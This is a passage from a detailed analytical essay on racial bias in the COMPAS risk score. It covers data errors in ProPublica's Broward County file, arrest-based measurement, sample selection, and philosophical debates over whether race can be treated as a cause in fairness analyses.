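| Errors in the model | The same data with the formula, or with a more flexible model | The racial difference disappears without any new variables |
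| Errors in the public record | The criminal history that COMPAS staff entered | Replacing the public counts with these entries removes the difference |
| Interviewers' judgment | An experiment in which staff assess identical cases that differ only in race | Staff record different answers for black and white defendants |

Full answers and raw scores would be especially useful because the COMPAS formula contains no randomness, so the scores should contain no noise apart from typing errors, as Rudin and colleagues point out. A correct model of the formula should therefore reproduce nearly every raw score exactly, whereas most statistical models of human behaviour leave a lot unexplained even when they are correct. A model that doesn't reproduce the scores is missing an input or using the inputs incorrectly, and its estimate of a direct effect deserves little trust.

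Even a perfect reconstruction of the scoring formula would not let researchers divide the gap into indirect and spurious parts. It would show how many points a defendant receives for being out of work, but not why more black than white defendants are out of work. To learn why, researchers would need information from earlier in people's lives, such as where they grew up, which schools they attended and how employers treated them.

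## How do arrest records and the choice of sample distort the analysis?

Even with full questionnaire answers, the Broward County data would have other faults. ProPublica made a mistake in assembling the file. The file also records arrests instead of offences and covers only people who had already been arrested, and its follow-up period includes time that some of them spent in custody. Each of these faults can change the estimated racial gaps, and some can either widen or narrow them.

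### The missing cutoff date

ProPublica collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if their assessment took place by 1 April 2014. The reporters applied this cutoff to defendants with no new arrest but kept everyone who had a new arrest within two years, including people assessed as late as December 2014. Barenstein found the mistake by plotting defendants by assessment date. Everyone in the file who was assessed after 1 April 2014 had a new arrest.

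There were 998 of these people. Without them, 2,253 of 6,216 defendants had a new arrest within two years (36.2 percent), instead of 3,251 of 7,214 (45.1 percent). Removing them changes some of the figures in the dispute much more than others:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| New arrest, among people rated higher risk | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
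| New arrest, among people rated low risk | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

The false positive rates stay the same because Barenstein removed only people with a new arrest. The false negative rates hardly change because the 998 people removed had much the same scores as the other people with a new arrest. Of those removed, 62 percent had a higher-risk rating, compared with 63 percent of the others. The figures in the second and third rows are calculated from both people with and people without a new arrest, so they fall when the surplus arrests are removed.

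ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction, while Northpointe's is slightly weaker. Among people rated higher risk, the gap in rearrest rates between black and white defendants grows from 4 to 6 percentage points, so COMPAS departs further from predictive parity. The two standards also conflict slightly more. If both groups had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate, the corrected base rates would make the false positive rate for black defendants 1.73 times the rate for white defendants, up from 1.63 times in the original data.

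The mistake matters less for causal analyses. Correcting the counts raises the racial gap in higher-risk ratings from 24.0 to about 24.7 points, and the gap in new arrests from 12.1 to 12.6 points. The error could still change how an analysis divides those gaps, but it cannot explain why most of the gap is an effect of race in one analysis and all of it is spurious in another.

### Arrests and offences

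A correct rearrest rate still depends on two things: how often people offend, and how often police arrest them when they do. Leaving aside wrongful arrests and people who offend more than once,

$$P(\text{new arrest}) = P(\text{new offence}) \times P(\text{arrest}\mid\text{offence})$$

Unequal policing affects both the prior arrests that go into the score and the later arrests that researchers use to check it.

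Suppose that 40 percent of defendants in every neighbourhood and racial group will commit a new offence. Police make an arrest after 75 percent of offences in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods and after 25 percent in lightly patrolled ones. For simplicity, suppose also that everyone in the heavily patrolled neighbourhoods has prior arrests and nobody in the others does.

| | Heavily patrolled | Lightly patrolled |
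|---|---|---|
| Prior arrests | Yes | No |
| New offence | 40% | 40% |
| New arrest | 30% | 10% |

A tool that uses only prior arrests would give people in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods a risk of 30 percent and people elsewhere a risk of 10 percent. Those scores are perfectly calibrated for rearrest among both black and white defendants. But if three-quarters of black defendants and a quarter of white defendants live in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods, the average score is 25 percent for black defendants and 15 percent for white defendants. The score makes black defendants look more dangerous even though black and white defendants behave identically. Checking the score against new arrests cannot reveal this, because the same policing produced both the prior arrests and the new ones.

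*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) quotes a real case of the same problem from Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans. Police there arrested black men so often for trivial things that she could infer little more from a black man's three past arrests than that he lived in the city, whereas three arrests on a white man's record suggested serious trouble.

Unequal policing also changes how the causal estimates for rearrest should be interpreted. Plečko and Bareinboim found almost no direct effect of race on rearrest. If police arrest non-white people more readily for the same conduct, that result implies that non-white defendants offended less than white defendants of the same age and with the same record. The direct effect of 6 points on the score would then be even harder to justify. If police arrest non-white people less readily, the result implies that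 non-white defendants offended more.

Which is true seems to depend on the crime. There is ample evidence that racial minorities run a higher risk of arrest for offences that police go out looking for, such as drug and traffic offences, according to Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. Their own study concerned violent crime, where many researchers had treated arrests as a nearly unbiased measure. They used police reports from 16 states between 2007 and 2016, covering about 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, and calculated how often an offence led to an arrest:

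| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

White offenders were more likely to be arrested for every crime, but much of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, where 89 percent of the people reported for simple assault were black, 26 percent of these offences led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, where 57 percent were black, 54 percent did. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates, but combining the two areas produces a 15-point gap in arrest rates.

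After adjusting for location, the victim and the circumstances, Fogliato and colleagues found that the odds of arrest were about 27 percent higher for white offenders than for black offenders in robberies, and only 3 to 4 percent higher in assaults. They found no significant difference for murder and rape. They distrust these figures because the estimate changed size, and sometimes direction, depending on which crimes they analysed. In simple assaults and rapes with black victims, for example, white offenders appeared less likely to be arrested. They also cite Lantz and Wenger's study of black and white people who had committed a crime together, which found that the black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. Comparing people involved in the same incident is better evidence of how officers treat individuals because it removes differences between incidents, though crimes that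 black and white offenders commit together may be unusual.

Low arrest rates in places with many black offenders are not necessarily good for black residents. Fogliato and colleagues discuss two possible explanations. Police may put less effort into crimes with black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. In either case, a score trained on arrests would understate violent offending in a city like Memphis.

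The study is limited as evidence about Broward County because Florida is not among the 16 states, the records mostly count Hispanic people as white, and they include only crimes known to the police. In 2019 victims reported about two in five violent victimisations to the police. Victim surveys offer a partial check, and the racial make-up of violent offenders in them roughly matches that of people arrested. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they know of no evidence that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. The surveys are some evidence of a difference in violent crime, but they cannot establish whether there is one in crime generally.

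Most of the new arrests in Broward County were not for violent crimes. Tests of the general recidivism score count these arrests, including drug arrests, so biased arrest data are more likely to exaggerate black defendants' offending in those tests than in tests of the violence score.

### A sample of arrested people

Everyone in ProPublica's file had an arrest before the COMPAS assessment. If race affects who gets arrested, the black and white people in the file may differ in ways the file does not record. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) analysed this problem for police use of force in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*. They imagined officers who stop white people only for serious crimes but stop other people whatever they are doing. The white people in the records would then be more dangerous on average than the others, and officers might use force against a larger share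 of them, which an analyst could mistake for bias against white people.

The same thing can happen with a risk score. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 black and 1,000 white residents, 100 people in each group have a serious drug problem. Police arrest all 200 of them, along with 300 other black residents and no other white residents. A white person's chance of a high score is 60 percent with a drug problem and 20 percent without one. Interviewers judge black people more harshly, which raises their chance by 10 percentage points in both cases.

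| | Residents | Arrested | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, drug problem | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| White, no drug problem | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Black, drug problem | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Black, no drug problem | 900 | 300 | 90 |

In the arrest records, 60 of 100 white people (60 percent) and 160 of 400 black people (40 percent) have high scores. An analyst without data on drug problems would conclude that the assessment favours black people by 20 percentage points, when it disfavours them by 10. If police had arrested 33 of the other black residents instead of 300, the two rates would be almost equal and the analyst would see no bias.

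Selection can also exaggerate bias. Suppose instead that police ignore minor offences in black neighbourhoods, so that they arrest 300 white residents without a drug problem but no black residents without one. High scores would then go to 70 percent of arrested black people and 30 percent of arrested white people. The gap would appear to be 40 points, though the true effect is still 10. The assault figures above suggest that this could happen in practice.

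To gauge the possible effect of selection, Knox and colleagues reanalysed records of police stops in New York City from 2003 to 2013. An analysis that ignored bias in the decision to stop people attributed 10 percent of the uses of force against black and Hispanic people to discrimination. Their corrected estimate was 39 percent. The records do not include people whom officers saw but did not stop, so the correction needs an outside estimate of the share of stops of black and Hispanic people that would not have happened to white people in the same circumstances. Knox and colleagues set this share at roughly a third, based on a separate analysis. They later published a corrigendum about the estimates in one of the article's tables, so the exact figures need some caution.

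Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, replied that selection does not necessarily invalidate a study of arrested people. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to bring charges. The arrest happens after the officer perceives the person's race but before the prosecutor does. A researcher can therefore ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently if the same file had described a person of another race, even if the arrest itself was discriminatory.

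This requires a condition that they call *subset ignorability*:

$$Y(z) \perp Z \mid X,\ \text{arrested}$$

Here $Z$ is race as the prosecutor perceives it, $Y(z)$ is the decision the prosecutor would make if that race were $z$, and $X$ is the other information in the researcher's data. The condition means that, among arrested people with the same $X$, black and white people would receive the same decisions on average if the prosecutor perceived them as the same race. Gaebler and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data with biased arrests and biased police reports. They recovered the true amount of discrimination in charging when they adjusted for everything the prosecutor saw, but underestimated it when they left out the police report.

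They then studied 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. After adjustment, prosecutors charged black people 0.8 percentage points less often than similar white people, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.8 points less to 0.2 points more. This estimate covers only the charging decision, not any earlier discrimination that affected the arrests, police reports or criminal records.

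In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), Knox and colleagues examined subset ignorability and warned again that selection can lead to severe underestimates of discrimination. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because Gaebler and colleagues accept that discrimination is hard to measure when one officer makes both decisions, especially in the use of force, the case Knox and colleagues had analysed.

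A COMPAS assessment is more like the prosecutor's decision, because jail staff interview people whom someone else has arrested. In the invented example, an analyst who had the answers to the drug questions could compare arrested people who have a drug problem and find the correct difference, 70 versus 60 percent. The public Broward data lack those answers, so subset ignorability is doubtful in that data.

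The indirect effect is even harder to estimate, because an effect that runs through prior arrests begins before people enter the data. In the example, police would not have arrested 300 of the black people if they had been white, so those 300 would have had no COMPAS score. A causal analysis limited to arrested people still assigns each of them the score they would have had as a white defendant, so it misses the effect of being arrested in the first place.

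### Detention and supervision

Court decisions after an assessment can change who is arrested later. Barenstein cites the economist Cowgill, who found in ProPublica's data that COMPAS scores influenced bail decisions at the cutoffs between risk bands. According to Cowgill, the resulting detention affects later outcomes, including recidivism. The recidivism data that researchers use to test the score therefore depend partly on the score itself.

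Detention can make a score look better or worse than it is. Suppose two defendants each have a 40 percent chance of a new arrest, but one has a higher score and a judge keeps him in jail. If he loses his job and his chance rises to 50 percent, his higher score will look accurate, even though detention created the difference in risk. If jail deters him and his chance falls to 30 percent, his score will look too high. Either distortion would affect black defendants more if judges detained them more often.

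People in custody have little opportunity for a new arrest, so ProPublica counted two years outside jail and prison. But it again treated the two outcomes differently, dropping people with no new arrest if custody had left them with less than two years of freedom, while keeping people with a new arrest even if they had less. Barenstein's analysis implies that this rule dropped roughly a tenth of the people with no new arrest who were assessed before mid-January 2014, and 29 percent of those assessed just before the April cutoff. The rule inflates the rearrest rate of people who spent a long time in custody. If black defendants spent longer in custody than white defendants, it also inflates the racial gap.

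The overall effect is probably small. Barenstein's survival analysis of the full file estimated a two-year rearrest rate of 34 percent, close to the corrected 36 percent.

Release decisions can also shrink the measured gap in rearrest rates. Researchers can observe whether someone reoffends in the community only if a court releases them, a problem Bao and colleagues call *selective labels*. If judges released only the safest black defendants but a wider range of white defendants, the rearrest rate among released black defendants would understate the rate for all black defendants.

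Supervision after release can either raise or lower the number of recorded rearrests. Probation and parole officers watch people closely, which may uncover offences that would otherwise go unnoticed. But they can also send someone back to custody for breaking a rule, which prevents any new arrest that would have followed. Han and colleagues checked whether such returns could explain the racial gap they had found among defendants rated low risk. They repeated the analysis without assuming that returns to custody were unrelated to the risk of a new arrest, and the gap remained.

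### COMPAS as a benchmark

Computer scientists often test new fairness methods on ProPublica's data, but Bao and colleagues argue that they should stop using it as a routine benchmark. A benchmark needs correct answers to compare the methods against, and nobody knows which defendants in Broward County actually reoffended. A method that equalises error rates measured by rearrest may make error rates measured by actual offending less equal. Bao and colleagues cite research showing that imposing fairness on mislabelled data can reduce both accuracy and fairness, measured against the true labels.

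They also criticize the two-year follow-up because it continues after many defendants' cases have closed, while bail decisions concern the period before trial. They add that the racial categories treat Hispanic as a race, and that an earlier study of criminal justice data found that officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they classified as black.

Researchers who know little about the courts can also misread the data. A member of Bao's team had reviewed several papers that treated a high-risk rating as the result a defendant would want, because the dataset codes it as "positive". Such errors persist partly because reviewers expect papers to use a dataset once an influential paper has used it, and authors sometimes add an experiment in less than a week to satisfy them. Bao and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask for well-designed simulations instead, and that researchers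 work with specialists when they want to make claims about criminal justice.

Some researchers who accept these criticisms still use the COMPAS dataset. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges the concerns but reports results on COMPAS as a purely technical comparison with an earlier method tested on the same data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field, finds that the data were extremely useful for drawing attention to algorithmic fairness but have serious limits as an all-purpose benchmark.

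Bao and colleagues criticise papers that use the data to promote a method, but exempt studies of a particular risk score. Much of the causal work on COMPAS falls between the two. Nabi and Shpitser, Rho and colleagues, and Plečko and Bareinboim all used the Broward data to demonstrate new techniques. Reducing prior offences to two values, or grouping Hispanic defendants with another race for convenience, may be harmless in a demonstration, but it matters a great deal when readers take the result as a finding about racial bias in Broward County.

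## Can race be treated as a cause at all?

Every causal decomposition starts by setting a white defendant's race to black, and some statisticians and philosophers think that this has no clear meaning. Researchers would have to explain what it means even if they had perfect data on Broward County, covering every offence, every questionnaire answer and every stop that did not lead to an arrest.

### Holland's objection

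The statistician Paul Holland made the best-known case against treating race as a cause in a 1986 article, which Kohler-Hausmann (2019) examines closely in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. Holland bases his account of causation on experiments, defining the effect of a treatment on someone as the difference between their outcome with it and their outcome without it. A cause must therefore be something the same person could be exposed to or not, such as a drug programme that a defendant can attend or skip. Holland and Donald Rubin summarised this requirement in the slogan "No causation without manipulation". In Holland's view, race is an attribute, and a person whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit. Race therefore has no effects in this sense, and a "race effect" in a regression is only an association.

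A further problem is that race, if it is a treatment, begins at birth, before nearly everything else about a person. Kohler-Hausmann's example is the comedian Eddie Murphy, who wore white make-up in a 1984 television sketch to find out how New York treats white men. Had Murphy been white all his life, his schooling, speech and humour might all have been different. Similarly, we can't ask how many people would have taken the Washington metro if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated in 2017 without also imagining a different election result. Philosophers call this *backtracking*, because changing an event requires changing what came before it.

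Holland still saw a use for data on race. In *Causation and Race* (2003), he recommended studying how race interacts with variables that researchers can manipulate. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) also discusses this proposal. A court could, for example, remind randomly chosen defendants of their hearing dates and check whether the reminders help black and white defendants equally. That experiment would measure the effect of reminders but would not explain the racial gap in risk scores.

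The economist James Heckman objected that Holland had confused the practical problem of measuring an effect with the theoretical problem of defining it. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, agrees that practical limits are not decisive. No ethics board would approve an experiment that forced people to smoke, but it is clear what the experiment would involve. For Weinberger, the important question is whether race can vary independently of a person's other characteristics.

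To study race as a cause, researchers could imagine changing a person's appearance, how others see them, their genes before birth, or the racial inequality of their society. Each change could affect a risk score differently. Holland's conclusion is therefore too strong, but "the effect of race" is ambiguous until an analyst says which change they mean.

### The constructivist objection

Kohler-Hausmann thinks that the debate about manipulation misses a deeper problem, which concerns what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, develop the argument mainly for sex and extend it to race. Applied to a risk score, it has five steps:

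1. Race is a social status and not a bodily trait. Practices such as slavery and segregation gave certain physical features their social meaning, and such practices and meanings make up the category.
2. Some of the things that causal diagrams show as effects of race are therefore part of what race is. Segregated neighbourhoods and heavy policing are plausible examples.
3. Causal diagrams assume *modularity*, which means that an analyst can change one mechanism and leave the others as they were.
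4. Modularity fails when the supposed effects are parts of the supposed cause, because changing the parts changes the whole.
5. An analyst therefore cannot change race, hold policing fixed and call the result the effect of race alone.

The second step relies on a distinction between causing something and constituting it. A thrown rock causes a window to break a moment later. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms constitute a water molecule rather than cause it, so removing one hydrogen atom leaves a different substance. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the distinction to religion. A diagram with an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" implies that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what being Catholic means.

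They also argue that discrimination would not be a distinctive wrong if race or sex were only a trait. An admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is acting irrationally and perhaps unkindly, but earlobes have no wider significance. If society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would be a more serious wrong. In a decomposition, that steering would be an indirect effect, yet it is part of what makes the direct effect discriminatory.

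The argument is more convincing about society than about individuals. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a particular Catholic may skip Mass. Similarly, some black defendants have no prior offences. A natural direct effect can be understood as an average of changes made to one person at a time while society stays as it is, so it does not require a world in which race has lost its present meaning. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that individual cases matter only for what they show about the category. That is reasonable for someone studying inequality, but a defendant may care only whether race affected one decision in his own case.

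The second step also leaves open which features constitute race, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not offer a test. A long-standing pattern of arresting black people more often might be part of what race is, though one man's two prior arrests hardly are.

### Counterfactuals in machine learning

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, criticise counterfactual fairness, which requires a prediction to stay the same in a hypothetical world where the person belongs to another group. They consider three theories of race. If races do not exist, there is no race to change. They argue that if race is a social construct kept as a category to fight injustice, it may make no sense to vary it for other purposes. Only the theory that races are biological kinds seems to allow the change, and they reject it as scientifically outdated.

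This dismisses the constructivist option too quickly. Something can be socially constructed and still change, as citizenship does when a country naturalises someone. A problem arises only if race cannot vary separately from its supposed effects, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue.

Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask which hypothetical world to use. "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission" may be true if we imagine the same application with a different box ticked, but false if we imagine her with a different childhood. They describe counterfactual fairness as changing race while everything else about the person stays the same. That description fits a direct effect better, because counterfactual fairness in a structural causal model holds only the background variables fixed and lets everything downstream of race change. In their checklist for designers, they do address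 these downstream changes when they ask how anyone knows which characteristics depend on race. They want designers to state what they take race to be and justify the choice, but don't propose banning counterfactuals.

### Perceived race

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, answer the manipulability objection by studying perceptions of race instead of race itself. The experimental unit is now the decision-maker, and the treatment is the race they perceive. Greiner explains in *Timing Is Everything* that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives a person's race. Anything that happened earlier can be a control variable, even if past discrimination influenced it. Gaebler and colleagues used this approach in their study of prosecutors.

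The timing can determine which variables an analysis should control for. In a lawsuit over traffic stops in Alamance County, North Carolina, the government's expert analysed 20,059 forms to see whether officers treated Latino drivers differently after stopping them. According to Kohler-Hausmann, the judge faulted the analysis partly because it did not control for factors such as drivers' attitudes towards the police. But an officer observes those attitudes after perceiving the driver's ethnicity and may have provoked them, so controlling for them could hide discrimination.

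Greiner and Rubin's method assumes that perceiving someone as black means the same thing to every decision-maker, that it doesn't matter how the perception arises, and that one decision doesn't affect another. They also acknowledge that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events".

For a risk score, the method works at every stage except the calculation itself:

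| Stage | Who perceives the defendant's race | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic stop | Police officer | Compare stops in daylight and darkness |
| Charging | Prosecutor | Change the race stated in a case file |
| COMPAS interview | Jail staff | Present identical cases that differ in race |
| Calculation of the score | Nobody | None |
| Bail | Judge | Present the same score and record with a different race |

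The formula calculates a score from answers without anyone perceiving the defendant's race, so perceived race can explain how those answers arose but not how the formula uses them. Weinberger makes a similar point about hiring. An employer's perception of an applicant's race cannot explain why the applicant already lacks qualifications, so it cannot replace race on the indirect route, though the perceptions of earlier teachers and employers might explain the lack. Similarly, five prior arrests reflect at least five decisions by police officers, who perceived the defendant's race on each occasion. To combine all these perceptions into one effect of race, an analyst would have to imagine everyone treating the defendant as white throughout his life, which raises Holland's problem again.

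Han and colleagues cite both Hu and Kohler-Hausmann and Kasirzadeh and Smart, and respond by making perceived race the causal variable in their COMPAS study, but they do not specify who perceives it or when. The change also weakens their assumption that race has no direct influence on the time to a new arrest. It may be plausible that race itself does not make people reoffend sooner, but it is much less plausible that an officer's perception of someone's race never leads to an arrest.

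Constructivists also reject the idea that a decision-maker first sees a neutral candidate and then adds race. In Kohler-Hausmann's example, an employer in a city that has long neglected its black schools may value the same high school diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (2024), argue that perceptions of race are often inseparable from perceptions of other relevant features. This is a serious difficulty for a study of interviewers, who may interpret the same answer differently when a black defendant gives it than when a white defendant does. It does not arise for the formula, which gives a third arrest the same weight whatever the defendant's race.

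### Race as a bundle of elements

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’*, accept that race is a social construct but reach the opposite conclusion to Kohler-Hausmann's. They divide race into elements such as skin colour, name, dialect and neighbourhood. Nobody can change the whole bundle, but researchers can change the name on an application or study people who move to another neighbourhood.

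This approach suits a scoring formula because an analyst who has the formula can change one input and recalculate the score. Even ProPublica's regression allows a rough version of this calculation. Taking two prior offences off the record of the 30-year-old black man in the earlier example lowers his estimated chance of a higher-risk rating from 37.5 to 25.9 percent. If the COMPAS formula is linear, as Northpointe's guide states, the effects of several such changes on the raw score add up, though their effects on the risk band may not, because the band changes only when the score crosses a cutoff.

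However, calculating the effect of two priors does not establish that it is an effect of race. Weinberger criticises Sen and Wasow for not explaining which elements belong in the bundle or how they relate to race as a whole. He would call a name on a résumé a sign of race rather than a part of it. Kohler-Hausmann objects that changing one element may change how the others work. For example, if black neighbourhoods were no longer poor, a name associated with black people might no longer put employers off.

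### Equalising a mediator

VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, explain that they wanted to interpret race coefficients causally without imagining changing race itself. Their proposal, developed for health research, is to ask how much racial inequality would remain if an intervention gave black people the same distribution of social and economic circumstances as white people.

For a risk score, we can equalise criminal records instead. In the invented example with a 28-point gap, giving black defendants white defendants' mix of short and long records removes 15 points and leaves 13. These equal the indirect and direct effects in one version of the decomposition, but they now describe the result of a reform. The analyst no longer has to assume that race and the score have no hidden common cause, but must still assume that no hidden factor, such as neighbourhood, affects both the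 record and the score.

The result also depends on how the records become equal. Deleting arrests from the files changes only the part of the score based on the record, whereas making fewer arrests may also help people keep their jobs, which improves their answers on the vocational scale. VanderWeele and Robinson note that the interpretation depends on whether analysts control for circumstances early or late in life. Equalising childhood neighbourhoods, for example, would leave any gap caused by later discrimination by employers.

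Kohler-Hausmann questions the assumption that race would still be related to health in the same way after such a large social change. This objection is weaker for a scoring formula, whose weights stay the same until the company revises them. It becomes stronger over a longer period, because a company that refitted the formula after a major police reform might find that prior arrests predicted new arrests differently.

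### Manipulating the signal of race

Weinberger based his own reply on experiments in which researchers send employers similar résumés with different names. In a well-known study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, employers were less likely to call back applicants with stereotypically black names. The researchers chose the names using birth records and a survey, and left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were more common among black people but which respondents did not identify as black.

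In Weinberger's terms, race is a category $C$, the name is a signal $S$ that normally tracks it, and the callback is an outcome $Y$. The researcher keeps the applicant's race the same, changes $S$ from the value it would have for a black applicant to the value it would have for a white one, and observes $Y$. The name matters only because employers treat it as information about race, so the experiment tests for racial discrimination and not for a dislike of certain names.

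He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Society decides that originals are worth more than forgeries, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original. But a researcher can label an original as a forgery and see whether buyers offer less. Authenticity is different from the label, even though its value is a social convention.

Kohler-Hausmann agrees that such experiments can provide evidence of discrimination, but she denies that they isolate the effect of race. In her view, they are persuasive because their design reflects a widely shared moral belief that applicants with those credentials deserve equal treatment. People who hold either account may therefore accept the same experiment and the same finding of discrimination.

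Signal manipulation works best when the signals are few and easy to separate. Weinberger describes a restaging of a 2016 presidential debate in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, copying their words and gestures. Many spectators liked the male Clinton less than the original. This does not rule out discrimination against her by voters, because the same smile can make a different impression on a man's face. A fair test would have to change so many gestures that it would be unclear what had stayed the same. An in-person COMPAS interview might have this problem, but changing the name on a written case file would largely avoid it.

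The reply does not apply to the calculation of the score, because changing the name on a completed questionnaire does not change the score. An answer about employment might carry information about race, but so do the qualifications on a résumé, and the experiment deliberately holds those fixed. Weinberger mainly discusses people and institutions that detect race, and sets aside practices such as redlining, which work through proxies.

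### What survives if the objection succeeds

The philosopher James Woodward accepts much of the criticism without giving up causal analysis. In *Race as a Cause* (2026), he argues that claims about race as a cause often involve unclear counterfactuals and violate modularity. He recommends studying the specific economic and social mechanisms that produce racial disadvantage.

The earlier example of unequal policing, in which black and white defendants offended equally but had different average scores, shows how this could work. If police everywhere made an arrest after half of all offences, everyone would have the same chance of a new arrest. A tool fitted to the new records would produce no racial gap in average scores, and we can work this out without supposing that anyone's race changes.

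Even if race is not a cause, many of the quantities in a causal analysis keep a clear meaning:

| Quantity | Status if race is not a cause |
|---|---|
| Racial gap in high scores | Unaffected |
| Effect of one input on the score | Unaffected |
| Effect of an official's perception of race | Meaningful under Greiner and Rubin's assumptions, which constructivists dispute |
| Gap remaining after records become equal | Meaningful as a prediction about a reform |
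| Natural direct and indirect effects of race | Only a description of group differences |
| Division between indirect and spurious effects | No causal meaning |
| Score a black defendant would have had if he were white | Undefined |

If race cannot be treated as a cause, Plečko and Bareinboim's figures for COMPAS would still describe how much of the gap in high-risk ratings is associated with age and sex, how much with recorded offences and charges, and how much with none of these. But nobody could say how much of the gap race had caused, and their disagreement with Rho and colleagues, who classified the entire gap as spurious, would have no correct answer.

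Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace causal diagrams of race with *constitutive diagrams*, which show the social facts that make up a racial category. These diagrams are meant to support a moral argument about which procedures are fair, given what the category is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not explain how to calculate anything from them. On their view, splitting a 28-point gap into 13 direct and 15 indirect points does not determine how many of those points are discriminatory.

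## Which routes from race to a risk score count as discrimination?

An analyst can report that part of a racial gap is direct and part indirect without deciding whether either part is wrong. In the invented example with a 30-point gap in high scores, 13 points were direct, 15 passed through the criminal record, and 2 were spurious because black defendants were younger. Suppose the analyst could also divide the 15 points. Nine arise because police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily, which gives black residents more prior arrests for the same conduct. The other six arise because employers turn away black applicants, and some of those left without work commit offences. People who accept all these figures can still disagree about how much of the gap is discrimination:

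| Position | What counts as discrimination | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Only the direct route is unfair | Direct effect | 13 |
| Some mediators are acceptable (here, conduct but not policing) | Direct effect and policing | 22 |
| Every route from race is unfair | Direct effect, policing and employment | 28 |
| Any gap is unfair (statistical parity) | All of these and age | 30 |

The first three positions differ only in their list of forbidden routes. The route from race through policing to prior arrests and then to the score is the clearest example of why this difference matters.

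### Only the direct route is unfair

On this view, the nine points due to policing are not discrimination by the score. The agency gives the same score to any two defendants with the same record, whatever their race. Its staff do not decide where police patrol, so they should not be held responsible for the results. The view also fits the employment ruling that Pearl cites, under which a court imagines that only the person's race is different.

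The main objection is that people with the same record may have behaved differently. In the earlier example, a 30-year-old black man has two priors because of heavier policing. Comparing him with a white man who also has two priors ignores that cause.

The standard is also very easy to meet. If a formula leaves out race and the causal diagram contains all its inputs, the direct effect is zero, even if one of those inputs is the defendant's postcode. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges that group, even without recording customers' race.

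### Every route from race is unfair

Kusner and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, *counterfactual fairness*. A score meets it if each person would have the same chance of any given score had their race been different. For someone of race $x$ with record $w$ and confounders $z$, the condition is

$$P(Y_0 = y \mid x, w, z) = P(Y_1 = y \mid x, w, z)$$

where $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ are the scores the person would receive if white and if black. The calculation holds the person's background variables fixed but lets the record change along with race. The black man with two priors must therefore get the score he would have had with the record of a white man who behaved as he did.

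Meeting this standard can require an agency to use race. Suppose a person's recorded arrests are $W = U + 2X$, where $U$ is the number they would have under light patrols and $X$ is 1 for a black person. A score based on $W$ alone changes with race, but one based on $W - 2X$ does not, because $W - 2X = U$. Kusner and colleagues similarly prove that, in the red car example, a linear regression on car colour alone is unfair but adding race makes it fair. This remedy fails in their second example, where a city predicts arrests to allocate police. An ordinary regression reproduces the bias because the arrests it predicts depend on the same patrols.

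The moral argument for counterfactual fairness is that nobody chooses their race, so nobody should lose their liberty because of something that results from it. Kusner and colleagues add that counterfactual fairness changes the conflict between fairness measures. If race influences rearrest, they argue, a designer should predict something that race does not influence, and the groups will then have equal base rates. The base rates are sure to be equal only if race and the new target have no common cause. For example, if black defendants are younger for a reason other than their race, the base rates may still differ.

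The strongest objection concerns the six points that pass through employment, which in the example reflect real offences with real victims. A judge deciding whether to release someone has reason to care about that risk even if employers' discrimination produced it. Chiappa and Gillam (2018) make a related objection in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*. They do not consider the effect of sex on Berkeley admissions unfair when it passes through choice of department. Kusner and colleagues partly agree. Their supplement offers a version of their standard that covers only the routes an analyst considers unfair, and they accept the Berkeley gap if applicants freely chose their departments.

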